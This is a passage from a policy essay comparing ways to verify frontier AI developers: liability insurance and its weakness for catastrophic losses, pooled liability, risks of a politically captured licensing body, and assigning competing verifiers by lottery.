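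Weil replies that insurers have covered new risks, such as satellite launches, before they had a history of claims. They can charge more when a system is hard to assess, which would give developers a reason to be open. This argument is convincing for harms such as fraud or data breaches, which are common enough to produce claims and small enough for insurers to pay.

An insurer's incentive to assess risk accurately is much weaker for catastrophes. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Suppose a developer has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing a loss that large, and its policy covers up to $1 billion. The expected harm to society is $16 billion a year, but the insurer expects to pay only $1 million. It has almost no financial reason to distinguish between a one in 1,000 risk and a one in 10,000 risk.

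Weil acknowledges that an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor in such cases, and suggests several additions. All frontier developers could share the cost of a catastrophe that one of them caused, as owners of US nuclear reactors do under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Developers would then want their rivals to have strict verifiers, because they would suffer from each other's mistakes, as kosher agencies do. The government could cover losses beyond what insurers can pay, and courts could award large damages for near misses.

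Weil would also keep targeted public oversight of extreme risks. But this requires the same expertise that Weil doubted the government could provide for licensed verifiers. Insurance would therefore reduce the government's work but leave it the hardest part. Weil's best answer is that the same precautions often reduce both ordinary and extreme risks. Stronger security against theft, for example, makes both ordinary claims and catastrophes less likely.

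### The risk of giving one authority control

A single body that assigns or certifies AI auditors could come under political or commercial influence. AI developers might capture it, but Ball worries as much about other groups. Doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies have reason to fear competition from AI, and they could press a central regulator to restrict the technology. With several private bodies, none could impose its mistakes or favouritism on every developer.

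Recent events in the United States, such as the House's vote to abolish the PCAOB, make this a real concern. The Federation of American Scientists says that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent and more open to partisan influence. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected in August that a White House plan for evaluating frontier models would keep secret which companies it covered, what criteria it used and who its "trusted partners" were. An authority that kept these details secret could punish a developer for political reasons, or approve a friendly one, and outsiders could not tell.

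Competing verifiers reduce this risk but do not remove it, because the government still decides who gets a licence. An administration that wanted to favour one developer could threaten that developer's verifier. Ball would limit the licensing body to approving, investigating and removing verifiers, and have both Congress and the president choose its members. Hadfield and Clark add that politicians might dictate the details of regulation anyway after a serious accident. They also say that no market can make up for a government unwilling to regulate powerful companies.

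These fears apply more to some forms of assignment than to others. Officials have much less power under a public lottery among several licensed verifiers than when they can choose any auditor for any developer. A lottery also still allows verifiers to develop different methods. They would have less commercial reason to improve those methods, though, because a better verifier would win no more work. The government might have to give the most accurate verifiers more entries in the lottery, and it could measure accuracy only as well as its re-tests allowed.

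Even Fathom, which generally supports competing verifiers, says that a competitive market suits voluntary verification better than compulsory verification. It wants verification to be compulsory for catastrophic risks, because the stakes are too high to let developers opt out. The case for letting developers choose their verifier is also weakest for these risks, because there are fewest developers and mistakes are hardest to discover. Assigning verifiers by lottery under published rules would take that choice away from developers, with less political risk than giving a regulator wide discretion, although whoever controlled the list of eligible verifiers could still leave out a strict one.
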